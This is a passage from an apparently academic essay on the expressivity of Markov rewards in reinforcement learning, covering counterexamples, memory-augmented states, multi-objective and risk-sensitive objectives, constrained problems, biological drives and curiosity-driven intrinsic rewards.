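A task can have a reward that expresses it in each of two environments, but no single reward that expresses it in both. In the proof, the agent moves from the start to state A or state B with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 takes it to the other state. In the second environment, the actions' effects are swapped. Alice wants action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first environment, this policy takes the agent to A and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B expresses the task. In the second, the same policy takes the agent to B and keeps it there, so the signs have to be reversed.

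This proof allows the reward to depend only on the state. If it may also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each wanted action works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that other examples would hold even for rewards that depend on the action, and the two rooms provide one. Suppose Alice ranks 11 first, 12 and 21 equal second, and 22 last, and the buttons don't affect where the robot goes. If 60% of its discounted visits are to the first room, the tie between 12 and 21 requires the extra reward for pressing button 1 rather than button 2 to be 1.5 times as large in the second room as in the first. If only 40% of the visits are to the first room, the extra reward in the second room must be two thirds of that in the first. No single reward can therefore express Alice's ranking in both environments, although each environment has a reward that does.

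Alice can put the constraints from several environments into one linear program, which will find a shared reward if there is one. That helps only if she can list the environments in advance. If she can't, a reward that expresses her task in the environment she tested may express a different task elsewhere.

### States that the agent never reaches

One of the counterexamples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* is much less convincing than the rest. The environment has two states, but the agent never reaches the second. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. No reward can rank this policy above the one that takes action 2 in both states, because the agent does the same thing under either policy.

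Bowling and colleagues object that such a preference concerns impossible outcomes. In their framework, two policies that produce the same histories are equally good. Miura excludes these tasks as degenerate before proving any results.

The complaint is fair. If Alice cares what the agent would do in the second state, she presumably thinks it could end up there, perhaps because somebody might carry it there. Her model of the environment should include that possibility. Once it does, a reward that penalises the wrong action in each state makes her policy the only optimal one, however small the probability of reaching the second state.

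The same complaint applies to the grid task if the robot always starts in the same cell. "Always right" then visits only part of one row, so it is indistinguishable from a policy that goes right in that row and up everywhere else. Letting the robot start anywhere removes the problem. The ring and the two rooms don't have this problem, because their acceptable policies visit every state.

### Adding memory to the state

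The standard reply to the remaining examples is to change the state. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) points out that a reward on the current state doesn't require a memoryless environment, because the state can include a summary of the past. This technique, called *state augmentation*, has been routine for decades. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) describes an algorithm that takes a reward defined on the past and automatically builds an equivalent problem with a Markov reward.

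On the grid, the state only needs to combine the robot's cell with the direction of its last move, with a fifth value for "not moved yet". Changing direction has a cost of 1, and every other move, including the first, has a cost of 0. A robot that keeps its direction then has a total cost of 0, and any other robot has a positive total cost. In the two rooms, the state needs to include the last button pressed, and pressing it again has a cost. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) repaired this example with a simple procedure for constructing states.

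Many everyday tasks need only a little memory of the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) adds a single bit of memory to reward an agent only the first time it achieves a goal.

The price depends on what the agent has to remember, because each value of the memory needs its own copy of the grid. For a grid of 100 cells, the largest possible numbers of states are:

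| What the reward depends on besides the cell | Values of the memory | States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 100 |
| Whether the robot has already reached a goal | 2 | 200 |
| The last direction, or none yet | 5 | 500 |
| Progress through 20 landmarks in a fixed order | 21 | 2,100 |
| Which of 20 landmarks the robot has visited, in any order | about 1 million | about 105 million |
| The last 20 moves | about 1.1 trillion | about 110 trillion |

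The two rows about landmarks show that how much the robot must remember depends on the task. If the order is fixed, it needs only a counter. If the robot can visit them in any order, it needs a yes-or-no flag for each landmark, and every extra flag doubles the number of states. *HIRL* (2016) uses flags of this kind to avoid storing the whole history, which can require even more states.

*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives each rule its own memory. The sizes multiply when rules are combined, so three rules with five values each need 125 combined values. Some rules need unlimited memory, such as a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a cell, which needs a new value for every visit. *Reward Machines* (2020) lists counting among the things its finite memory cannot express.

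For some learners, the problem is easier than the number of states suggests. An exact solution needs a cost-to-go for every state, but a neural network can reuse what it learned while heading right when it reaches a similar position while heading up. Compressing the past also helps. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) finds it intractable to search all history-dependent policies, and instead adds only the reward accumulated so far to the state.

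The agent must also have access to the memory. If only Alice remembers the robot's last direction, the costs will look arbitrary to the robot, like penalties for a puddle it can't sense. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that the conversion to a larger state is usually done in advance, with complete knowledge of the environment and the reward. A learner with a fixed set of state variables can't benefit from this conversion, so the paper develops algorithms that learn from experience what the agent needs to remember.

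### Does memory save the hypothesis?

A defender of the cost hypothesis could do without memory. Alice would accept any direction, so she can ask for "always right", which a cost can express. But she wanted to leave that choice to the robot. If a wall blocks the way to the right, the robot will push against it, even though going left would have been acceptable.

With memory, Alice can specify the task she had in mind. The grid and the two rooms don't refute the cost hypothesis when it is read as a claim that some additive cost exists, because that claim doesn't require the cost to use the original state. Abel and colleagues asked a narrower question, in which the states are given along with the environment. They note that rewards based on history raise the further question of whether the states must change too.

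Still, this reply makes choosing what to remember part of specifying the behaviour, and the hypothesis gives no guidance on how to choose. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes memory that an agent needs because it can't observe everything from memory that belongs to the structure of the task. The robot's last direction is of the second kind, like the tourist's record of museums already seen, because predicting where the robot will be doesn't require it. Adding the last direction to the state puts part of Alice's goal there, and the costs of 0 and 1 are meaningless without it.

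*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that such tasks are more common in practice than tasks with Markov rewards. If unlimited memory is allowed, the hypothesis holds only for the trivial reason given earlier, so a version worth defending must require the memory to be small. The grid task easily meets this requirement, with five values and one penalty in place of a list of acceptable policies, but a task that depends on every one of the last 20 moves, with no shorter summary, does not.

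## Several goals, risk and absolute limits

Adding memory solved the problems in the grid, the two rooms and the museum tour because they arose only from limits on what the reward could depend on. Memory helps less when a designer cannot rank two goods, dislikes gambles, or will not accept an accident in exchange for any benefit. These attitudes conflict, or seem to conflict, with completeness, independence and continuity respectively, the axioms that justify judging everything by one expected total. They are a bigger problem for Sutton's claim, which requires a ranking of all policies, than for the cost hypothesis, which requires only the best behaviour.

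### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness requires a designer to have a view on every pair of options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues that may be incomparable, such as justice and mercy. A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £10 to the salary. Someone who cannot compare a career in law with one in music will probably still be unable to choose after the law job adds £10. No pair of numbers can represent this, because the law job would have to equal the music job both before and after the rise.

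*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to *Reward is enough*, makes the best-known case for keeping goals separate. It argues that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and the harm it may do to people, animals and property, and the engineers who would set the weights are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. An agent trained on a single number also has little information to use when the priorities change. Under the paper's proposal, the system learns a good policy for every possible set of priorities, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and revise the selection.

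Defenders of a single reward answer that any choice implies a trade-off. Once the overseer has selected a policy, the car drives as if delay and harm had an exchange rate. They are right about behaviour, since every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. But it doesn't follow that the overseer had an exchange rate in mind. The robot's path round the puddle was compatible with any soaking cost above 3, and an overseer can likewise settle one hard case without having a view on all the others. So incomparable goods are a real problem for Sutton's claim but a small one for the cost hypothesis. Keeping the costs in a vector postpones the trade-off until somebody has to act, which is useful when the priorities are still in dispute.

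### What a weighted sum leaves out

Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues agree, but point out that some sensible compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose policy A yields 10 units of one good and none of another, and policy B yields the reverse. A coin toss between them gives an expected 5 of each, while policy C yields 4 of each for certain. If the weights on the two goods are w and 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C is never optimal.

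| Policy | Expected amounts | Weighted sum | Smaller expected amount | Expected value of the smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever w is, either A or B scores at least 5, so no weighting ranks the coin toss above both. Yet the coin toss is the best policy for someone who judges by the smaller of the two expected amounts. C never comes first either, even though only C guarantees some of each good.

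Skalse and Abate proved a general version. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards produces that order too. Except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking given by a rule that judges a policy by its worst objective, puts one objective strictly first, counts how many targets the policy meets, or maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold. They compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He showed that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

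Preferring the coin toss conflicts with independence. A and B are equally good, so replacing a certain B with a coin toss between A and B should make no difference, yet it raises the score from 0 to 5. The person's preferences are still complete, because "the smaller expected amount" compares every pair of policies.

A defender of independence can reply that, if the two goods are benefits to two people, the coin toss may appeal because it is fair. The designer can then put a visible toss into the history and reward an allocation that follows it. If fairness is not the point, the toss is a strange choice, because one of the two people always ends up with nothing. A designer who dislikes that should score each outcome by the smaller of its two amounts and then take the average, as in the last column, where C wins. That score is a utility function on histories, and an ordinary reward can express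 it if the state includes both running totals.

Miura's pair of limits for the two rooms with buttons also used vector rewards. Such limits can single out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one, and the number of limits need not exceed the number of unacceptable policies. But if the robot can act at random, the limits may fail to exclude unacceptable behaviour. For example, it could toss a coin at the start and then press the same button for ever. Its expected total for button 2 would be 5, well within Miura's limits of 2 and 8, but it would never press different buttons in the two rooms, as the task required.

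### Risk and the running total

Given a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, many people would take the 50. Both options have an expected total of 50, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of rewards would be indifferent between them. If the value of a total is instead its square root, the sure 50 is worth about 7.1 and the gamble 5, so an agent that maximises expected value would take the 50. This cautious agent still satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence.

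The fifth axiom fails because the right choice depends on how much the agent already has. If the sure amount is reduced to 45, an agent with nothing should still take it, since √45 is about 6.7. An agent that already has 10,000 should gamble, because its expected square root is 100.249 with the gamble and 100.225 without it. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and every course of events is possible, no Markov reward can have a total that is a curved function of another reward's total. The usual formulas for risk aversion are all curved functions.

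Adding the running total to the state solves the problem. The reward for each step is then the increase in the square root of the total. An agent with nothing receives a reward of 10 for earning 100, while an agent with 10,000 receives about 0.5. The rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this running total the agent's *stock* and builds a general method on it. The method uses a *distributional* learner, which estimates how likely each possible return from a state is, whereas an ordinary learner estimates only the average. At each step, the method adds the stock to the possible future returns of every action and picks the action whose resulting distribution scores best on the designer's measure. Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples. The designer sets the stock to −3 at the start,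 lets each apple add 1, and scores the final total by its distance from 0. The same trained agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2. In the video game Pong, a single agent trained this way could reach various scores on request.

With discounting, the method divides the stock by the discount factor at every step to keep past and future rewards in the same units. It then works only if shrinking all amounts by that factor never reverses the designer's ranking. The square root meets this condition, but the exponential curves common in economics do not. For tasks that never end, the guarantee also requires a curve of limited steepness, and the square root is too steep near zero. The paper proves that a reward on the enlarged state can reproduce an objective only if the objective is an expected utility and meets the shrinking condition.

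### Preferences that the running total cannot repair

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that no expected utility can reproduce. The first choice is between 1 million for certain and a gamble that pays 1 million with probability 89%, 5 million with probability 10%, and nothing with probability 1%. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people choose the certain 1 million in the first case and the chance of 5 million in the second.

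If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 u(5 million), and the second implies the opposite. Keeping a running total of what the person has received doesn't remove the contradiction, because the total is zero before either choice.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply getting nothing, and giving the two different utilities removes the contradiction. This may well be accurate about people. But if any feeling about what might have happened can be part of the outcome, independence no longer rules anything out, and the defence resembles the copying cost.

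Another reply is that the pattern is a mistake. Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn, and 89 of them pay 1 million each in the first case and nothing in the second. The person chooses only if one of the other 11 is drawn, and is then offered the same options in both cases, a certain million or 10 chances in 11 of 5 million. Allais's pattern means choosing differently according to what the 89 undrawn tickets would have paid, which is hard to defend as a goal for a machine.

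Independence also conflicts with some measures of risk that researchers deliberately use. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. With a fraction of one half, a sure 0 scores 0 and an even chance of −1 or 2 scores −1, so the sure 0 is better. Now mix each option half and half with a sure 2. The first becomes an even chance of 0 or 2 and still scores 0. The second gives −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its worst half averages 0.5 and it is now the better option.

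No reward has conditional value-at-risk as its expected total. But the expected amount by which the return falls below a chosen threshold is an additive cost, and with the right threshold, the policy that minimises this cost also maximises conditional value-at-risk. The right threshold depends on the environment and the starting state, and the distributional method finds it by trying a grid of values. So the cost hypothesis holds within each environment for the best policy, but the cost does not preserve the ranking of the other policies.

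Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state overcomes it. A richer state does repair the behaviour, but the objective also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a free coin toss for a prize of 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than the score of 0 for no toss. An objective that makes an agent refuse a free chance of a prize is badly chosen, so the axiom looks sounder than the preference in this case.

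### Penalties and strict priority

Suppose an accident costs 10,000 and a shortcut gains 1. If the shortcut carries a 1-in-20,000 risk of an accident, its expected cost is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the agent takes the shortcut. The break-even risk is 1 in 10,000. Raising the cost of an accident to a million would lower the break-even risk to 1 in a million, but at any finite cost the agent will still accept some risk.

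A designer who thinks no gain can justify any risk of an accident violates continuity. The designer prefers a safe trip with the gain to a safe trip without it, and prefers both to an accident. But if the trip with the gain carries any chance of an accident, the designer prefers the safe trip without the gain. Vamplew and colleagues cite strict priorities of this kind as preferences that no single number can represent.

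Nobody puts safety strictly before every other goal. People drive to the shops for a pint of milk. If driving carries any risk at all, a car designed to put safety strictly first would never drive. People who say they want safety "at any price" usually mean that safety should have a very large weight, or that risk should stay below a fixed limit.

A fixed penalty for accidents can enforce even strict priority for avoiding them if the environment is small and fully known. Suppose that, apart from accidents, the costs of any two policies differ by at most 10, and that any two deterministic policies either carry the same risk of an accident or differ by at least 1 in 1,000. Minimising cost with a penalty above 10,000 per accident then gives the same policy as strict priority. But the designer has to know the smallest difference in risk, and the penalty may be too low if a new option makes that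 difference smaller.

Skalse and Abate describe a related instruction, that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In any one environment, a designer can penalise the states from which the agent cannot return. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward on states and actions expresses the instruction in all of them.

### Constrained decision problems

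A fixed limit on risk leads to a *constrained decision problem*. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines this as an ordinary decision problem with extra cost functions, each with a bound that restricts which policies are allowed. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route that earns 3 per trip and causes 4 accidents per million trips, and a slow route that earns 1 per trip and causes none. The limit is 1 expected accident per million trips.

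Always taking the slow route earns 1, and always taking the fast route breaks the limit. The best policy takes the fast route at random on a quarter of trips, which reaches the limit exactly and earns 1.5 on average. A designer could try to get this behaviour from a single reward by subtracting a penalty for each accident per million trips, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. If the penalty is below 0.5, the robot always takes the fast route, and if it is above 0.5, the robot always takes the slow one. At exactly 0.5 the routes tie, so every mixture is optimal, including the quarter mixture and taking the fast route every time.

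The right price therefore gives the value of the best policy but doesn't identify the policy. At a price of 0.5, either route is worth 1, and adding the value of the allowance, 0.5, gives the best policy's value of 1.5. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the value calculated from the right price always equals the best policy's value if some policy stays strictly within the limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that every solution of the constrained problem is optimal at the right price. A policy can be optimal at that price without solving the constrained problem, however, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) warns that finding a solution can be hard even when the price is known.

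Many algorithms adjust the weight on risk as they learn, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. *ReLOAD* (2023) considers a limit of zero. Expected risk cannot fall below zero, so the weight never comes down. In practice, an absolute limit then acts like a penalty that keeps growing, and the learner increasingly ignores its task.

Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such limits can violate independence. Always slow is better than always fast, which the limit forbids. Suppose roadworks close the fast route on three days in four, at random. A robot that takes the fast route whenever it is open meets the limit and earns 1.5, which is better than always slow. The roadworks mix both policies with the same third option, and this reverses their order. Continuity also fails, because the quarter mixture is better than always slow, but combining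 it with any chance of always fast breaks the limit, so no combination ties with always slow.

No expected additive cost makes the mixture the only optimal policy, just as none did for the coin toss between the robot's two routes across the yard. Here the designer has a reason to want the mixture, so this is the clearest exception to the cost hypothesis so far. A robot with memory could avoid the problem by taking the fast route on every fourth trip. For a single trip, probably no one wants the mixture. If the fast route is chosen at random, pedestrians face the same danger on that trip as they would from a robot that always takes it. Someone who objects to this wants to limit the risk on every trip, rather than the average risk.

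Limits of that kind are often easier to express. If the return must never fall below some level, the designer can penalise the expected shortfall, which is zero exactly when the policy always meets the limit. This penalty is an ordinary additive cost when the state includes the stock, but it works only if the limit can be met with certainty. A designer who regards all violations as equally unacceptable, however unlikely, gives a policy that fails one time in a million the same score as one that always fails. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that no expected utility scores policies this way, but its method can still optimise such an objective in tasks of bounded length without discounting. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) combines limits with measures of risk, and its version of the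 price method is exact under a technical condition.

Limits and penalties also lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the fast route comes to earn 300 instead of 3, a robot with a limit still causes 1 accident per million trips, whereas a robot with a penalty of 0.5 takes the fast route every time. A regulator would want the limit, but a hospital waiting for blood might want the penalty. A designer who wrote a penalty but wanted a limit will notice the mistake only when the reward increases.

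In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and judged that none can both express everything the others can and be optimised easily.

### Are biological drives minimum conditions?

Animals have to manage hunger, thirst, pain and temperature together, and Vamplew and colleagues take this as evidence against a single reward. Pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. But a reward can depend on the state, including how hungry the animal is, so a single reward function can contain an exchange rate that varies with hunger.

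Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede this but argue that the form of a drive matters, not the number of drives. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so a drive is a minimum condition to meet, not a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" faces a constrained decision problem. Its preferences can then violate independence and continuity, and its best policy may be random, such as foraging half the time. They conclude that no single reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal.

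The argument's weak step is from lethal limits to constraints on expected risk. A lethal limit applies to each life separately. A cost of 1 for dying and 0 for everything else makes the expected total equal to the probability of death, and minimising it satisfies all the axioms. Minimum conditions that are not immediately lethal are also easy to write as costs. If an animal needs a water level of at least 30, its cost can be the shortfall below 30, so levels of 50 and 80 both have zero cost and a sated animal has no reason to drink. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* formulates drives in this one-sided way. It also observes that Keramati and Gutkin's model of homeostasis, which rewards an animal for moving closer to its ideal internal state, uses exactly the reward that the paper's theorem produces.

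Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails, because evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank against one another. But completeness concerns the outcomes one agent might face, and grass and grasshoppers are not options for a single animal. Their own account of survival as a threshold, viable or not, gives a complete ranking with two levels. It ranks all viable outcomes as equal, which is different from being unable to compare them.

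They cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals, and that artificial agents built from several competing "selves" do better than agents with one reward in complex, changing environments. These findings bear on how brains and programs learn, but neither rules out describing the resulting behaviour with one sum, just as a company with many departments may still have one profit figure.

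A survival budget would be a real counterexample if animals had one. An experimenter could test for one by making a dangerous feeding place richer while keeping the danger the same. An animal that trades food against danger should then visit more often, but one that already uses its whole budget should not. Finding that an animal forages half the time would not show that it has a budget, because an animal that eats when hungry and hides when full also forages about half the time, without any randomness. Hamidi and Deacon's case is conceptual, and they report no such experiment.

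## Curiosity: exploring without an outside goal

Animals move around even when they are well fed and safe, though a cost for hunger and danger then gives them no reason to. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and monkeys gave up rewards for information that brought them no reward. Curiosity comes first in Herlau's list of reasons for doubting the cost hypothesis. The objection is that curious agents seek knowledge and novelty that no task cost requires.

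Agents sometimes explore because the knowledge will be useful later, and minimising an ordinary cost under uncertainty already produces this kind of exploration. Exploring for its own sake needs a different reward, and it is less clear that the hypothesis allows such a reward.

### Exploring because it pays

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, called arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.4, arm B gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives 0 on every pull. For a single pull, A is better, because its reward is 0.5 and B's expected reward is 0.4.

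With ten pulls, the agent can try B once and then stay with the better arm. If B is good, the agent collects 10. If B is worthless, it collects 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 from A. The expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7, compared with 5 for never trying B. The first pull of B yields 0.1 less than A on average, but it gives a 40% chance of an extra 0.5 on each of the nine later pulls, which adds 1.8 on average. Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*. Trying B first is better even with only two pulls, with an expected total of 1.1 compared with 1.

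This reward has no term for curiosity, but the state must include whether B is untested, known to be good or known to be worthless. The Bellman equation then applies as usual.

The calculation soon becomes impractical. If each arm wins at random with unknown odds, the agent has to count every arm's wins and losses. After 100 pulls, there are about 177,000 possible records for two arms and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten. Some problems of this kind have shortcuts, but in most environments the agent must also learn where its actions lead. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) considers an agent that allows for every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. That agent has an optimal way to choose actions, but no computer can work it out in finite time.

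Practical learners therefore use a bonus for unfamiliar actions instead of an exact plan. Modirshanechi (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, gives the formula for one well-known method, which rates each arm at

average payment so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The bonus shrinks each time the agent pulls the arm and slowly grows while it doesn't. The expected loss, compared with always pulling the best arm, grows only as the logarithm of t, and no method that reliably finds the best arm can improve on logarithmic growth in general. On arms A and B, the method is wasteful. Even if the first pull of B paid nothing, it tries B again on the fifth pull, because the formula takes no account of the fact that B always pays the same.

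In environments with many states, a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state, makes most choices nearly optimal with high probability. A bonus that shrinks faster loses this guarantee, although one proportional to 1/n comes close to the exact plan in another sense. In all these methods, the agent maximises a modified reward because the original reward is too hard to maximise directly.

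### Rewards for learning

An *intrinsic reward* depends on the agent's own learning or predictions, not on success at an outside task. A designer can add it to the task's reward or use it alone. Modirshanechi gives formulas for the first three rewards below, and the fourth is Schmidhuber's.

| Intrinsic reward | Formula for one step | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log P(s′) | the agent has rarely seen the new state |
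| Prediction error | −log P(s′ given s and a) | the agent did not expect its action to lead there |
| Information gain | d(P before, P after) | the observation changes the agent's predictions |
| Learning progress | C(old, h) − C(new, h) | the agent has found a shorter description of its history |

P is the agent's current estimate of a probability, and d measures the distance between two sets of predictions. C is the number of bits that the agent's old or new compression program uses to record the history h. Schmidhuber insists on testing both programs on the same history, so that the difference reflects a better program and not easier data.

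Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known weakness, the *noisy-television problem*. Suppose a screen shows one of 16 pictures at random at every step. The agent can never predict the next picture, so its prediction error stays at log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and an agent that maximises this error never leaves the screen. Rewarding accurate predictions instead would send it to a dark room, where it could predict everything.

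Learning progress avoids both traps. Recording 1,000 random pictures takes about 4,000 bits with the old program and with any new one, so the reward is zero. If the pictures repeat in a fixed order, the agent can eventually replace 4,000 bits with the first 16 pictures, which take 64 bits, and a short rule for repeating them. The reward for that discovery is about 3,900 bits, and after that the screen is boring. (Schmidhuber extends this account to art.)

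Information gain from the random screen also fades. If the agent is estimating how often each picture appears, the thousandth picture reduces its uncertainty about those frequencies by only about 0.01 bits. But the gain fades only if the agent can conclude that the pictures are random. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that someone who still suspects a hidden message may keep watching. Schmidhuber answers that a good learner also predicts its own progress, and loses interest in anything it has failed to compress for long enough.

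Rewarding a robot for learning can also help it with a task that isn't part of the reward. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that could push a joystick to move a toy crane, which could push a ball. If the robot had been rewarded only for moving the ball, almost every random sequence of movements would have earned nothing, and finding the first success by chance would have taken far too long. The researchers let the robot set its own goals and practise those on which it was improving most. It learned to control its hand, then the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball. Another robot moved about nearby, but the learner couldn't control it and so made no progress by attending to it.

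Oudeyer also warns that rewarding partial progress on a task can mislead. If a baby wants sweets from the top of a cupboard, a reward for getting closer to them encourages stretching up an arm, but the baby needs to learn to walk, push a chair and climb it.

### When the agent's reward should differ from the designer's

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured how much a curiosity-like reward can help. They simulated a bird on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it noticed a worm only when standing on it and did not remember which corridors it had checked.

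The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. One version of the bird received a reward of 1 for each worm and nothing else. For another, the researchers searched for the best reward of the form

0.147 × (ate a worm) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where the two weights are the ones the search found, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action at once earns nothing, while repeating it after ten steps earns about 0.89. They compared both birds with one that moved at random and one that remembered which places it had checked.

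| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Designer's goal, with memory of places checked | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. This was probably because it kept returning to where it had last eaten, the one place the new worm could not be. The best reward gave much more weight to variety than to worms, and the bird using it scored about two thirds as much as the bird with a memory.

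In another experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm and eating it took at most eight steps. A bird that could plan eight steps gained nothing from a different reward, and neither did one that could not plan at all. For birds between these extremes, the best reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from its designer's goal.

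The idea comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who define an *optimal reward function* as

r\* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

where F is the designer's score and h is the history that a given agent produces when it learns from r. The average is over a range of environments. In their example, F counted the steps on which a simulated animal was not hungry. Water counted for nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With too large a penalty, the animals stayed well watered but ate less.

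Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made exploration and play enjoyable because they helped animals reproduce. An animal can then explore for its own sake, even though curiosity evolved because it aided reproduction. This weakens the objection that curious animals pose to the cost hypothesis, since behaviour with no visible purpose may still come from a reward that serves one.

The result also separates two uses of a reward. Bowling and colleagues ask which reward gives the same ranking as the designer's preferences, while Singh and colleagues ask which reward gets the best behaviour out of a particular learner. With the worms, the second kind of reward doesn't match what the designer wants, and the bird eats more because of it. Finding such a reward can take a lot of computation. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited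 computing resources because they show only that helpful rewards exist. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out that earlier searches didn't use what the agent experiences during its own lifetime.

### Variety as the objective

Moreno-Bote and colleagues reject the assumption that exploration serves reward. On their view, food and water are means, and the objective is to keep a wide variety of actions and states available in the future. They measure variety with *entropy*, which is log₂ n bits for a choice among n equally likely actions and zero for a choice that is certain. The agent maximises

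E[ Σ γᵗ ( H(action) + w H(next state) ) ]

where H is the entropy at step t and w is the weight given to unpredictable results.

With w = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, a room that always offers two actions is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits. Five forced steps down a corridor to a room with nine actions are worth 0.9⁵ × 3.17/0.1, or about 18.7 bits. The agent therefore strongly favours the corridor, even though it has no choices along the way. Food matters because an agent that runs out of energy has no more choices.

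In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulation of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The entropy-maximising agent visited every location unless the food gave very little energy. A second agent was rewarded for food and made enough random moves to match the first agent's survival time. It spent most of its time near one food source.

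This comparison tests only a reward for food, but a fixed reward can cover more than food. Sorg and colleagues' bird patrolled its corridors because its reward favoured actions it had not taken recently. The animal evidence has the same limitation. Monkeys that give up juice for useless information don't maximise juice alone, but they could still be maximising a sum that includes a reward for information.

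The better argument is that the entropy objective can make the coin toss between two routes the only best behaviour, which no ordinary additive cost could do. The toss earns 1 bit and a fixed choice of route earns nothing, because the reward for an action, −log π(a given s), depends on the policy π as well as on the state and action. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define intrinsic rewards by this dependence on the policy, and assume that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot represent them.

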